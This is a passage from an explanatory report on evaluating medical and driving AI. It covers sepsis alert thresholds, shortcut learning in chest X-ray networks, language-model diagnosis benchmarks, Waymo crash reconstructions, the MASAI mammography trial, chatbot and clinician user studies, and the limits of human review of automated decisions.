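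The results also depend on the choice of alert threshold. To reach a sensitivity of 60%, Michigan needed to send alerts at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at a score of 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, probably far fewer. Developers can also make a system look better than it is by trying many thresholds on the test set and reporting the best one. This makes little difference with thousands of diseased patients, but with 60, a chance result can look like an improvement. A fair test sets the threshold on one group of patients and measures the errors on another.

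The results also depend on what researchers count. The sepsis program produces a new score every 15 minutes, and the typical Michigan patient had 93 of them. If researchers count each hospital stay once and treat any alert before the onset of sepsis as a success, the sensitivity at Michigan is 60% and the positive predictive value is 13%. If they instead check whether sepsis followed each score within four hours, the sensitivity is 25% and only about one alert in 69 is right. Both calculations are correct. The count by stay is the one to use for a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch, and the count by alert is the one for a hospital that wants nurses to go to the bedside immediately.

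Finally, researchers should break the results down by group. The 2026 team compared patients by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences except those explained by how common sepsis was in each group. But only 32 Asian patients at Michigan had sepsis. In a group that small, a measured sensitivity of 60% has a 95% interval of roughly 43% to 77%, so the team could easily have missed a serious weakness. The clearer differences were between hospitals, which a breakdown by race alone would not have revealed. The program did worse at the two academic referral centres, where patients' cases were more complex and sepsis more often began after admission.

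### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

A program can pass a careful test on new patients from the hospitals it was trained on while relying on something other than signs of disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images came from patients with pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. Sorting the images by hospital alone would have given an AUC of 0.86.

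The network's AUC was 0.93 on new images from those two institutions and 0.82 on images from Indiana University, which had supplied no training data. The researchers also showed that a network could identify an X-ray's institution more than 99.9% of the time. Hospitals process their images differently, and technicians place small metal markers on the film, so the images contain many clues to their source. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a network uses a feature, such as one of these clues, that predicts the answer in the training data but has no reliable connection with the disease.

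Testing at a third hospital exposed the problem. Adding more images from the same two hospitals would not have, because the shortcut works on those images too. Developers can also crop out the markers, or balance the data so that the proportion of patients who are sick is the same for each hospital. Neural networks have improved greatly since 2018, but training still rewards whatever pattern predicts the answer, so there is no good reason to assume that newer ones avoid such shortcuts.

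Methods have also improved. The 2026 sepsis study covered four health systems, used live data, compared the old and new versions of the program on the same patients, and followed TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline on what researchers should report about prediction models. Even so, a successful external validation is evidence only about the place where it was done. The new program's positive predictive value was twice as high in Oregon as in Michigan, although the product is the same everywhere.

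### Language models and written cases

The sepsis program answers one narrow question, but a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can discuss any symptom in ordinary language. Testers of a language model therefore have to write open-ended cases and find a way to mark the answers.

In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test set of 5,000 simulated conversations about health. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries, and doctors wrote the 48,562 marking criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. OpenAI's own model GPT-4.1 does the marking. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reported that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another. OpenAI's newest models at the time, o3 and GPT-4.1 itself, scored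 higher than doctors who wrote their own answers. This marking probably favours long answers, because each extra sentence is another chance to satisfy a criterion, and busy doctors write short answers.

A harder version, HealthBench Professional, followed in April 2026. GPT-5.4, running in a product for clinicians, scored 59.0, and doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. Outside that product, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, close to the 47.0 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. According to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, in Becker's Physician Leadership, about a third of the examples came from doctors trying to make the models fail, and the hardest conversations were overrepresented by a factor of 3.5. A score of 59 therefore doesn't mean that the model handles 59% of ordinary questions well. OpenAI also built the test, and its own product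 came first, so an independent repetition would be stronger evidence than another point or two on the score.

In HealthBench the model responds to a conversation that someone else has written. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), describes a test in which the software has to gather the facts itself. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into exercises that open with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or program being tested then asks questions and orders investigations. A language model with access to the full case file reveals only the information requested, and invents a plausible result if the published case doesn't include one. Another language model judges the final diagnosis, and the researchers add up what the investigations would have cost.

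OpenAI's o3 reached the right diagnosis in 78.6% of cases, at an average cost of $7,850. Microsoft's own system, which has o3 play a panel of five doctors who challenge one another, reached 79.9% at about $2,400, or 85.5% at $7,184. The 21 doctors who took the test were right in 19.9% of cases on average, at an average cost of $2,963.

The doctors were at a disadvantage in the comparison. All were generalists, the cases were ones that generalists would normally refer to a specialist, and the researchers barred them from using search engines and other online sources because the answers are online. The marking seems to have been fair. Although o3 marked its own diagnoses, doctors at Microsoft independently marked 112 diagnoses and disagreed with o3's marks on only five, usually because o3 had been too strict.

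A more serious limitation is that every patient in the set was ill, usually with something unusual. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives. A program that flags a rare disease in everyone could do well on these cases, then lead to brain scans for thousands of people with ordinary headaches. Without knowing the program's specificity, nobody can calculate its positive predictive value or net benefit in a family doctor's office.

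The strongest test of this kind from 2026, in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), used the written records of 76 randomly selected real cases from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. OpenAI's o1 and two senior doctors each proposed diagnoses from the records at three stages of the patient's care. Two other doctors marked the answers without knowing which came from the software, and for most answers both said they couldn't tell. The table gives the share of cases in which o1 and each senior doctor named the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

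| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After seeing the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right in nine more cases than the better of the two doctors, and in two more at admission. Two doctors are too few to represent the profession, and the markers gave the same score only 54% of the time. The comparison is still better evidence than the journal cases, because nobody had edited the records to make a puzzle. The result probably understates what current models can do, since o1 dates from December 2024 and OpenAI has replaced it.

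The researchers also gave 143 of the journal's published cases to o1-preview, an earlier version of o1. Some of these cases may have been in its training data. The model listed the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the cases from before its training data ended and 73.5% of the later ones. That difference could be due to chance, but the later group contained only about 34 cases, so the comparison can't rule out that the model did better on the earlier cases partly because it had memorized some of them.

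Even tests on real records leave out much of a doctor's work. By the time o1 read a case, a nurse or doctor had already spoken to the patient and decided which facts to write down. The software didn't have to notice that a man who said he was fine was grey and sweating, or decide whom to see first, whether to send someone home or what to do in the next five minutes. Emergency doctors often care more about those decisions than about the exact diagnosis. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey made a similar point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. He said the claim in the press release that the software beat doctors at emergency room decisions was too optimistic, because the software had only given second opinions.

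Testers can use simulated patients to restore the conversation missing from stored cases, but *EarlyDx* (2026) warns that these exchanges differ from real clinical records, so it uses real admission records instead. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) adds images and laboratory results from patients at a public hospital in a poorer country, where such software might be most useful. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), real clinic patients typed messages to a diagnostic program, but that study was a trial rather than a test on stored cases.

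### Scenario tests, log replay and simulation

Driving is harder to test from records than X-ray diagnosis, because an X-ray stays the same whatever the software concludes about it, while a car's actions change what happens next. If the car brakes early, for example, the drivers behind it act differently too.

In a scenario test, engineers specify a situation and what counts as passing. For example, a pedestrian might step out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 miles an hour. If the car begins to brake after 0.2 seconds and slows at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in about 14 metres. If it takes 1.5 seconds to respond, it needs about 31 metres and hits the pedestrian at roughly 22 miles an hour. Engineers can run this test with a dummy on a closed track, or simulate it thousands of times with different speeds, distances and light.

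In log replay, engineers feed new software the sensor recordings from a real drive. This is a good way to check whether a new release recognises a cyclist that the old one missed, but a poor way to test the driving itself, because the recording can't respond to what the software does. If the new software brakes two seconds earlier than the car did on the real drive, the camera images that follow show the road from the wrong position, and the recorded car behind doesn't react to the braking.

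A full simulation solves this by computing the consequences of each action, including how other road users respond. Waymo used it to separate the car's performance from that of the trained drivers aboard. When a driver took over, engineers simulated what would have happened otherwise. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports the collisions predicted this way alongside the real ones. Together they reflect the car's safety better than real collisions alone, as long as the simulation is accurate.

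### Waymo's reconstructions of fatal crashes

Waymo has also simulated its software in fatal crashes. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, reconstructed 72 that happened from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo was operating. They ran 91 simulations, each with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. When a crash involved two vehicles, they often tested the software in both positions.

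In 52 simulations the software took the place of the driver who had started the conflict, and it avoided every crash. This result is partly expected, because many fatal crashes begin when someone speeds, drives drunk or runs a red light, and software that obeys traffic law wouldn't create those situations. The other 39 simulations are a more informative test because the software had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided 32 of those crashes and made four less severe. In the remaining three, another vehicle struck the car from behind, and the outcome didn't change.

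The choice of crashes favours the software, because a human driver had failed in every one. The set leaves out dangerous moments that human drivers in Chandler survived by thinking quickly, some of which the software might have handled worse. A reconstruction can therefore show which human crashes the software would prevent, but not how many new ones it would cause.

To see whether the responses were good or merely better than those of the drivers who crashed, Waymo needed a standard of comparison. It built a model of a driver who is not impaired and always has her eyes on the conflict, and called it NIEON (non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict). No real driver is that attentive all the time. The model does need time to react, and how much depends on how suddenly the danger appears. As *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains, response time follows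 a straight line,

response time = a + b × ramp-up time

where the ramp-up time is how long the situation takes to turn from normal into a clear conflict. A car that drifts slowly into the lane gets a later response than one that swerves.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, tested Waymo's software and NIEON, a model of a perfectly attentive human driver, in reconstructed fatal crashes that someone else had started. NIEON prevented 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's software prevented 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. The software's advantage was only one crash in eight, the set of crashes was small, and the version tested is now several years old.

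Waymo uses the same model to set a pass mark for its wider scenario tests, which count both collisions and collisions likely to injure someone. Waymo can make the test harder or easier by changing *a*, which is roughly like choosing a quicker or slower human driver. At 30 miles an hour, adding 0.3 seconds to *a* lets the model driver travel another four metres before braking, so anyone relying on a claim that the software beats NIEON needs to know which value Waymo used. These tests cover only the responding role, so Waymo relies on other tests for problems the car causes itself, for instance by stopping where nobody expects it to.

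### Realistic road users and missing situations

The results of a simulated driving test depend on how realistically the simulated people behave. A car that pulls out too aggressively will pass if the other drivers always brake for it, and engineers may produce a car too cautious to merge if the other drivers never make room. Real people also adapt to automated cars. Drivers who have learned that these cars always yield may cut in front of them more often, and recordings made before the cars were introduced don't include that behaviour.

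Engineers can check the simulated drivers by starting them from the first few seconds of a real recording and comparing their later speeds, gaps and near misses with those of the real drivers. This works well for ordinary traffic, where recordings are plentiful, but less well for the last second before a crash, which matters most and is rarely recorded. Simulated sensors need a similar check, since computer-generated rain may be easier to see through than real rain.

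The best check on a simulation is to compare its predictions with what later happens on the road. The three reconstructed crashes that Waymo's software couldn't affect were all collisions from behind. According to Waymo's figures up to June 2026, its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than its human benchmark, but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle hit another from behind. This similar pattern modestly supports the simulations, because it concerns the types of crash that Waymo's cars avoid and not the total number.

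Even with perfectly realistic road users, engineers can test only the situations on their list. They collect scenarios from human crash reports, from test drives and from their own imagination. Human crash reports leave out mistakes that people almost never make, such as driving into wet concrete in a construction zone. The crash rate on the road depends on all situations, including the missing ones:

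crash rate = Σ (how often situation i occurs × chance of a crash in it)

Suppose the situations on the list together cause 0.1 crashes per million miles, and situations missing from it occur ten times per million miles. If the car crashes in 5% of the missing situations, they add 0.5 crashes per million miles. The true crash rate is then 0.6 per million miles, six times the rate the engineers calculated, even though every simulation was accurate.

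Engineers can estimate how much is missing from their records with a method devised by I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If they have recorded N unusual encounters and sorted them into types, and N₁ of the types have turned up exactly once, the chance that the next unusual encounter will be of a new type is about N₁/N. With 10,000 encounters and 300 types seen only once, that chance is about 3%. The estimate holds only for the roads and weather in which the engineers collected the encounters. It also depends on how finely they divide the types, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the new ones will be.

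### Decisions that these tests can support

Stored cases and simulations are most useful for rejecting a system. If diagnostic software misses half the tumours on clean scans from the hospital where it was trained, there's little reason to try it on patients. If a car hits a simulated child despite being given the child's exact position, it is unlikely to do better on a real street, where its information will be worse. A pass is weaker evidence, because the cases may have been easy or the system may have relied on a shortcut. Before rejecting a system that fails, evaluators should still check whether the reference answer was wrong or the simulation unrealistic, since either could make a good system fail.

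Tests on stored cases and in simulation are also an inexpensive way to find groups of patients or situations that a system handles badly. A developer can add a thousand scans from patients with dark skin or a rare implant, or simulate a thousand encounters with wheelchair users at dusk, without waiting for such cases to arise. If the system does poorly, the developer may narrow its intended use or operational design domain, or gather more training data before deployment.

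Hospitals and developers can use the results to choose the conditions for a first trial. A hospital planning to use the new sepsis program could run it on last year's records, set its own threshold and see how many alerts each ward would receive. Since the program seems better at recognising sepsis that begins before admission, the emergency department would be a sensible place to start. A robotaxi company could begin in the areas and weather where its simulations best match what its test drivers have recorded.

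None of these tests can show whether nurses will act on the alerts, whether fewer patients will die, or how the system will perform after a hospital changes its equipment or admits different patients. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) states that developers evaluate many AI medical devices mainly by retrospective testing or on fixed test sets. It says these methods can establish a baseline but are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The document sets no rules, but the limitation it describes applies to every test in which the cases were complete before the software processed them.

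## Trials with patients, clinicians and drivers

A radiologist who sees a reassuring score from a program may look less carefully at the scan, and a nurse who gets forty alerts in a shift may stop reading them. Tests on stored cases don't capture either effect. In a trial, researchers measure what happens when people use the software in their ordinary work, so the results reflect users' behavior and routines as well as the software.

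The most informative trials also assign people at random. Doctors who choose to use new software may be better trained or work in better-equipped clinics, so if their patients do well, the software may not be the reason. With random assignment, any other differences between the groups are due to chance, including differences that nobody recorded. However, trials are slow, and each one tests a particular version of the software in a particular setting. The developer has often released a newer version by the time the results appear.

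### The MASAI mammography trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram, because one reader alone misses more cancers. Many countries don't have enough breast radiologists to keep doing this. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that need only one reader.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues randomised 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. The hospital's image archive automatically assigned each woman to a group after the radiographer had taken her images, and neither of them knew which group she was in. The radiologists did know, because they could see the software's scores, but they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to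 read. This kept the best readers from gathering in one group.

In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they could also switch on marks showing suspicious areas after reading the images without them. The program also flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of examinations, and the radiologists had instructions to call those women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

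As a safety check, the researchers also decided in advance that after 80,000 women had joined, the trial would continue only if screening in the AI group was finding more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women. It was finding 6.1, so the trial continued. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the screening results for all the women, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added the cancers that appeared later.

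| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false alarms. These figures include 342 examinations that the software failed to process, which radiologists then read in the usual way. The researchers kept these examinations in the AI group because a hospital that buys the software will have such failures too.

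### Why the cancers found later matter most

An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Women who get a clear result don't have a biopsy, so researchers can find missed cancers only by waiting. Interval cancers tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening. The number of cancers found at screening is a less reliable measure of benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm.

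MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. The researchers decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in the AI group. At the control group's rate, that is about 35 more per 100,000 women screened. Lång and colleagues say the margin took account of the saving in radiologists' work.

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the 95% interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The result therefore passed narrowly, and would have failed with a margin of 15%. It also doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports a difference of 0.21 per 1,000 women in favour of AI, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. A health service that is short of radiologists could reasonably accept a small chance of 28 more interval cancers per 100,000 women to cut reading time by nearly half, but one with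 plenty of radiologists has less reason to.

Better reading can prevent only some interval cancers. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, studied 119 of them from a Swiss screening programme. Radiologists who looked again at the earlier mammograms saw signs of cancer in 31%. If the Swedish cases were similar, even perfect human reading would have prevented only about 29 of the control group's roughly 93 interval cancers. The AI group had about 82, and that difference of 11 is substantial compared with 29, if it is real.

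Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but was followed by only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomisation should have put nearly the same number of cancers in each group, and chance would rarely produce a difference as large as the remaining 65. So most of those cancers presumably would not have come to light during follow-up without AI. Some would have turned up at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused symptoms.

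Hernström and colleagues found three low-grade in situ cancers, the type most likely to be harmless, in each group, which is reassuring. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, interprets the extra cancers as a sign of benefit because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But a slow-growing tumour that would never have harmed anyone is also likely to be small and confined to the breast, and 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade. The next round of screening would provide better evidence, because radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group if AI mostly found dangerous cancers early.

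The trial is strong evidence for hospitals that would use the software in much the same way. All the mammograms came from one manufacturer's machines, and only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. Sweden calls back few women, about 2% in this trial. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so a hospital there would have no second reading to save and would be making a different decision. The trial didn't separate the effects of the scores and the marks, so a hospital that adopts only one of them can't count on the same result.

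### A trial of software that reads alone

The trial that supported the FDA's 2018 authorisation of IDx-DR, a retinal program, had no comparison group. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff with four hours' training took the photographs for the program. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images and a scan of the retina's thickness. A specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded these to give the reference answer.

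The researchers had discussed their targets with the FDA beforehand. Sensitivity had to exceed 85% and specificity 82.5%. Sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, after adjusting for the deliberate recruitment of extra high-risk patients. The 95% interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could still be below the target.

In a laboratory test, an almost identical program had a sensitivity of 97%. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest several reasons for the drop of ten percentage points. The laboratory's experts had graded the same flat photographs that the program used, while the Wisconsin graders could see more of the retina and detect swelling that a flat photograph hides. The clinic staff also took worse photographs than professional photographers do, and the patients were less carefully selected. A clinic that relied on the laboratory figure would expect to miss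 3 of every 100 patients with the disease but would miss about 13.

Of the 852 patients with a full reference grading, 33 got no result from the program because their photographs were too poor to grade, and 10 of those had the disease. The published sensitivity excludes these 33 patients. If the clinic sends all of them to an eye doctor, 183 of the 208 diseased patients (88%) get a referral, compared with 83% if it sends them home. The clinic's rule for failed photographs therefore affects patients about as much as a modest change in the software would.

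Another 40 patients had no complete reference grading. Even if the program had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, below the target but not disastrous. More trials should report such a worst case, because patients with missing data are often the difficult cases.

Ophthalmologists also miss cases. In earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, those who examined the eye directly caught between 33% and 73% of cases by the same standard. But ophthalmologists look for more than one disease. The program did not flag 6 patients with a possible sign of glaucoma or 13 with changes that can be an early sign of macular degeneration. It was not designed to, but patients may not realise this and may take a negative result to mean that their eyes are healthy.

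Without a comparison group, the trial could measure accuracy but not whether more patients got their eyes examined or kept their sight. A later randomised trial, ACCESS, tested whether more patients got examined. According to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye screening to 100%. That is a large benefit if those who test positive then see a specialist. Developers still use accuracy studies to support newer programs. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three such studies of one system, with more than 1,200 patients in all. Several of the paper's authors work for the system's maker.

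### Members of the public with a chatbot

Patients examined with IDx-DR have to do little more than sit still, but chatbot users must decide which symptoms to mention and how to interpret the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this.

Researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. In one, a student develops a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, three language models that were current in 2024, or to use whatever they normally would, which was mostly an internet search.

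The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when researchers gave them the full scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models' advantage over their users was much smaller in choosing what to do, which matters more for safety. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

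The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, well below the 94.9% they reached with the full scenario, partly because users left out important facts. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that the opening message was incomplete in 16. Users' final responses omitted about half of the relevant conditions the models had mentioned. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions users finally listed, 39% were correct, so users chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

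Small differences in wording could also be dangerous. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without real users would have predicted these failures. The models often scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions, even where fewer than 20% of their users gave the right answer. Simulated patients, played by another language model, did better than real people, naming a relevant condition in about 61% of cases, but their scores on each scenario were unrelated to how well real people did on it. This is a serious problem for developers who use simulated conversations to decide whether a chatbot is ready for the public.

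The participants were only imagining being ill, and someone in real pain might describe the symptoms more fully, or might panic and describe them worse. The models are also two years old. Newer ones may ask better questions before they answer, which would draw out some of the missing information. A higher exam score alone would not be evidence that they do, so a developer who claims that a newer chatbot has solved the problem should repeat the trial with it.

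### Clinicians with a language model

Early results from giving doctors AI were disappointing, even though doctors know which symptoms matter and so ought to get more out of a language model. Doctors gain little from the software if they can't tell when it is right. Bean and colleagues cite a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning*, in which access to a model did not improve doctors' clinical reasoning. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI did alone.

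A study in Kenya had better results, perhaps because its designers paid close attention to how clinicians would use the software. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested a tool called AI Consult at 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health. Most of the clinicians there are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. As they fill in a patient's record, GPT-4o checks it in the background and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians can ignore a yellow signal but have to open and acknowledge a red one before going on, and they still make the final decision.

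Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of the clinicians at each clinic, 57 in all, while 49 worked without it. Over 11 weeks the two groups saw nearly 40,000 patients who had agreed to the use of their data. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know the purpose of the study, then rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one fewer visit with a diagnostic error for every 18, and one fewer with a treatment error for every 14.

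These figures also imply that the raters judged about a third of ordinary visits to include a diagnostic error and more than half to include a treatment error. In a clinic with fewer errors to prevent, the same tool would do less good, and a larger share of its alerts might be needless.

The software produced this improvement only with support from managers. During the first month, clinicians with the tool left serious problems uncorrected almost as often as those without it. Penda could tell because the software ran silently for the control group and recorded the alerts it would have sent. Managers then held coaching sessions, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The effect grew after that. A clinic that installs the software without these measures should expect a smaller benefit.

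The result calls for caution because the raters saw only the written record, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller records. Some of the improvement, especially the 32% fall in history-taking errors, could be better note-keeping rather than better care. The study also randomly assigned 106 clinicians rather than 40,000 patients, so a few unusually good clinicians in one group could affect the comparison. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, selected the raters and supplied several of its authors. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also rated the visits, and its ratings showed a larger benefit than the doctors' ratings did, with 22% fewer treatment errors instead of 13%. That difference is a reason for caution when developers use language models to grade other language models' work.

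In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda also reached fewer than 40% of patients. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so even a real improvement in care would be hard to detect this way. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice caused harm, but such reports depend on someone noticing the harm and connecting it with the advice.

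### Whether a human reviewer makes a weak system safe

Penda's clinicians at first ignored good advice. The opposite mistake, accepting bad advice, is called automation bias. It is hard to measure in ordinary use because software tends to be wrong about difficult cases, which people also get wrong without it. If a radiologist and the software both miss a faint tumour, the radiologist may have trusted the software or may not have seen the tumour.

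Researchers can separate these explanations by planting errors. They choose scans with known answers and, for each scan, randomly assign readers to get correct advice, wrong advice or none. Suppose readers find 80% of the cancers unaided, but only 50% of the same cancers when the software has wrongly cleared them. The scans are equally difficult in both conditions, so the wrong advice caused the drop of 30 percentage points. Researchers have to plant errors sparingly, because readers who notice several will become more suspicious than they would be at work.

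MASAI gives some indirect evidence on how radiologists treat AI advice. These experienced readers clearly didn't accept every alarm, since they called back only 38.9% of the women the software had flagged as extra-high risk, despite being told to call back all but the obvious false alarms. Cases where they accepted a false reassurance are harder to observe. Hernström and colleagues explain that the scores were meant to create a "beneficial bias", making radiologists more suspicious of high-risk images and less suspicious of low-risk ones. That should reduce false alarms, but when the software gives a cancer a low score, only one radiologist reads the image, after seeing that score. The interval cancer rate includes any misses this caused, but the trial can't separate them from other misses.

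A simple calculation shows when review helps. Let e be the share of cases the software gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of the software's correct answers that the reviewer wrongly changes. The error rate after review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Suppose weak software is wrong in 20% of cases, and the reviewer corrects half of its errors but wrongly changes 2% of its correct answers. Review lowers the error rate to 11.6%, but if the reviewer working alone would have been wrong in only 10% of cases, patients were better off without the software. A hospital that compares the reviewed results only with the software's own results will miss this harm.

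Review can also make good software worse. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases, and the reviewer corrects half of the errors but makes 3% of the correct answers wrong, the error rate rises to about 5.4%. In Bean and colleagues' study, users left about half of the correct suggestions out of their final answers, far more than the 3% in this example.

Human review makes a weak system safe only if the reviewer catches nearly all of its errors, and a hospital needs to measure whether that happens. Reviewers are more likely to catch errors if they form an opinion before they see the software's, have information the software lacks, and have enough time to disagree.

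### Drivers who supervise

The driver of a Level 2 car also reviews the system's decisions, and has a second or two to respond. Carmakers and regulators would learn a great deal from a randomised trial that gave the automation to only half of a group of owners. Almost no such trials have been run on public roads.

The number of miles needed is one obstacle, but not an insurmountable one. Comparing two groups of equal size takes about 2.25 times as many miles in each group as Kalra and Paddock calculated for comparing one group with a known human crash rate, because chance affects both groups' rates. To detect a 20% difference in injuries, each group would have to drive about 360 million miles, which is 30,000 cars driving 12,000 miles each in a year. A large carmaker could do this by switching on a feature for a random half of its new cars. Detecting a difference in deaths would take some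 70 times as many miles.

The other obstacles are harder to overcome. Customers who have paid for a feature will object if a random draw takes it away. Those who have it can't be made to use it, and may use it mainly on easy roads. Pedestrians and other drivers would be part of the experiment without having agreed to it, whereas patients can usually refuse to join a medical trial. But selling the feature to everybody without a trial also exposes these road users to it without their agreement, so the objection to doing that is at least as strong. A company also has little commercial reason to run a trial that might show its product causes crashes.

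Without random assignment, comparisons are hard to interpret. The 11% rise in crashes that Koopman and Widen cite for a driver-supervised feature depends on statistical adjustment. If drivers tend to switch such a feature on when they are tired, tiredness may account for some of the extra crashes.

Researchers can randomise drivers safely in a simulator. In an experiment on Level 3 automation, they might have some participants watch the road and others watch a film, then issue a takeover request as the car approaches a blocked lane. They would record how long each driver takes to look up, take the wheel and steer around the obstacle. Measuring the steering as well as the reaction is important because a driver can grab the wheel in two seconds without yet understanding what is in the next lane.

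For Level 2, a test in which the car gives no warning is more revealing. The car might drift towards a barrier after half an hour of faultless driving, and the researchers would count how many drivers intervene in time. Each participant can be properly surprised only once, so these experiments need many people. If 10% of drivers fail to respond with one design of attention monitor and 20% with another, researchers need about 200 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 50 in each group, they would probably miss it.

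Better software can make a supervised car more dangerous if the driver becomes less attentive. Suppose a Level 2 system makes one mistake every 1,000 miles that would cause a crash without the driver's intervention. The driver has learned to expect these mistakes and catches 99.9% of them, so the car crashes once per million miles. Engineers then improve the software until it makes such a mistake only once every 10,000 miles. The driver goes for months without having to intervene, stops watching closely and catches only 95%. The car now crashes five times per million miles, which is five times as often as before and more than the 1.9 reported crashes per million miles that Kalra and Paddock give for human drivers.

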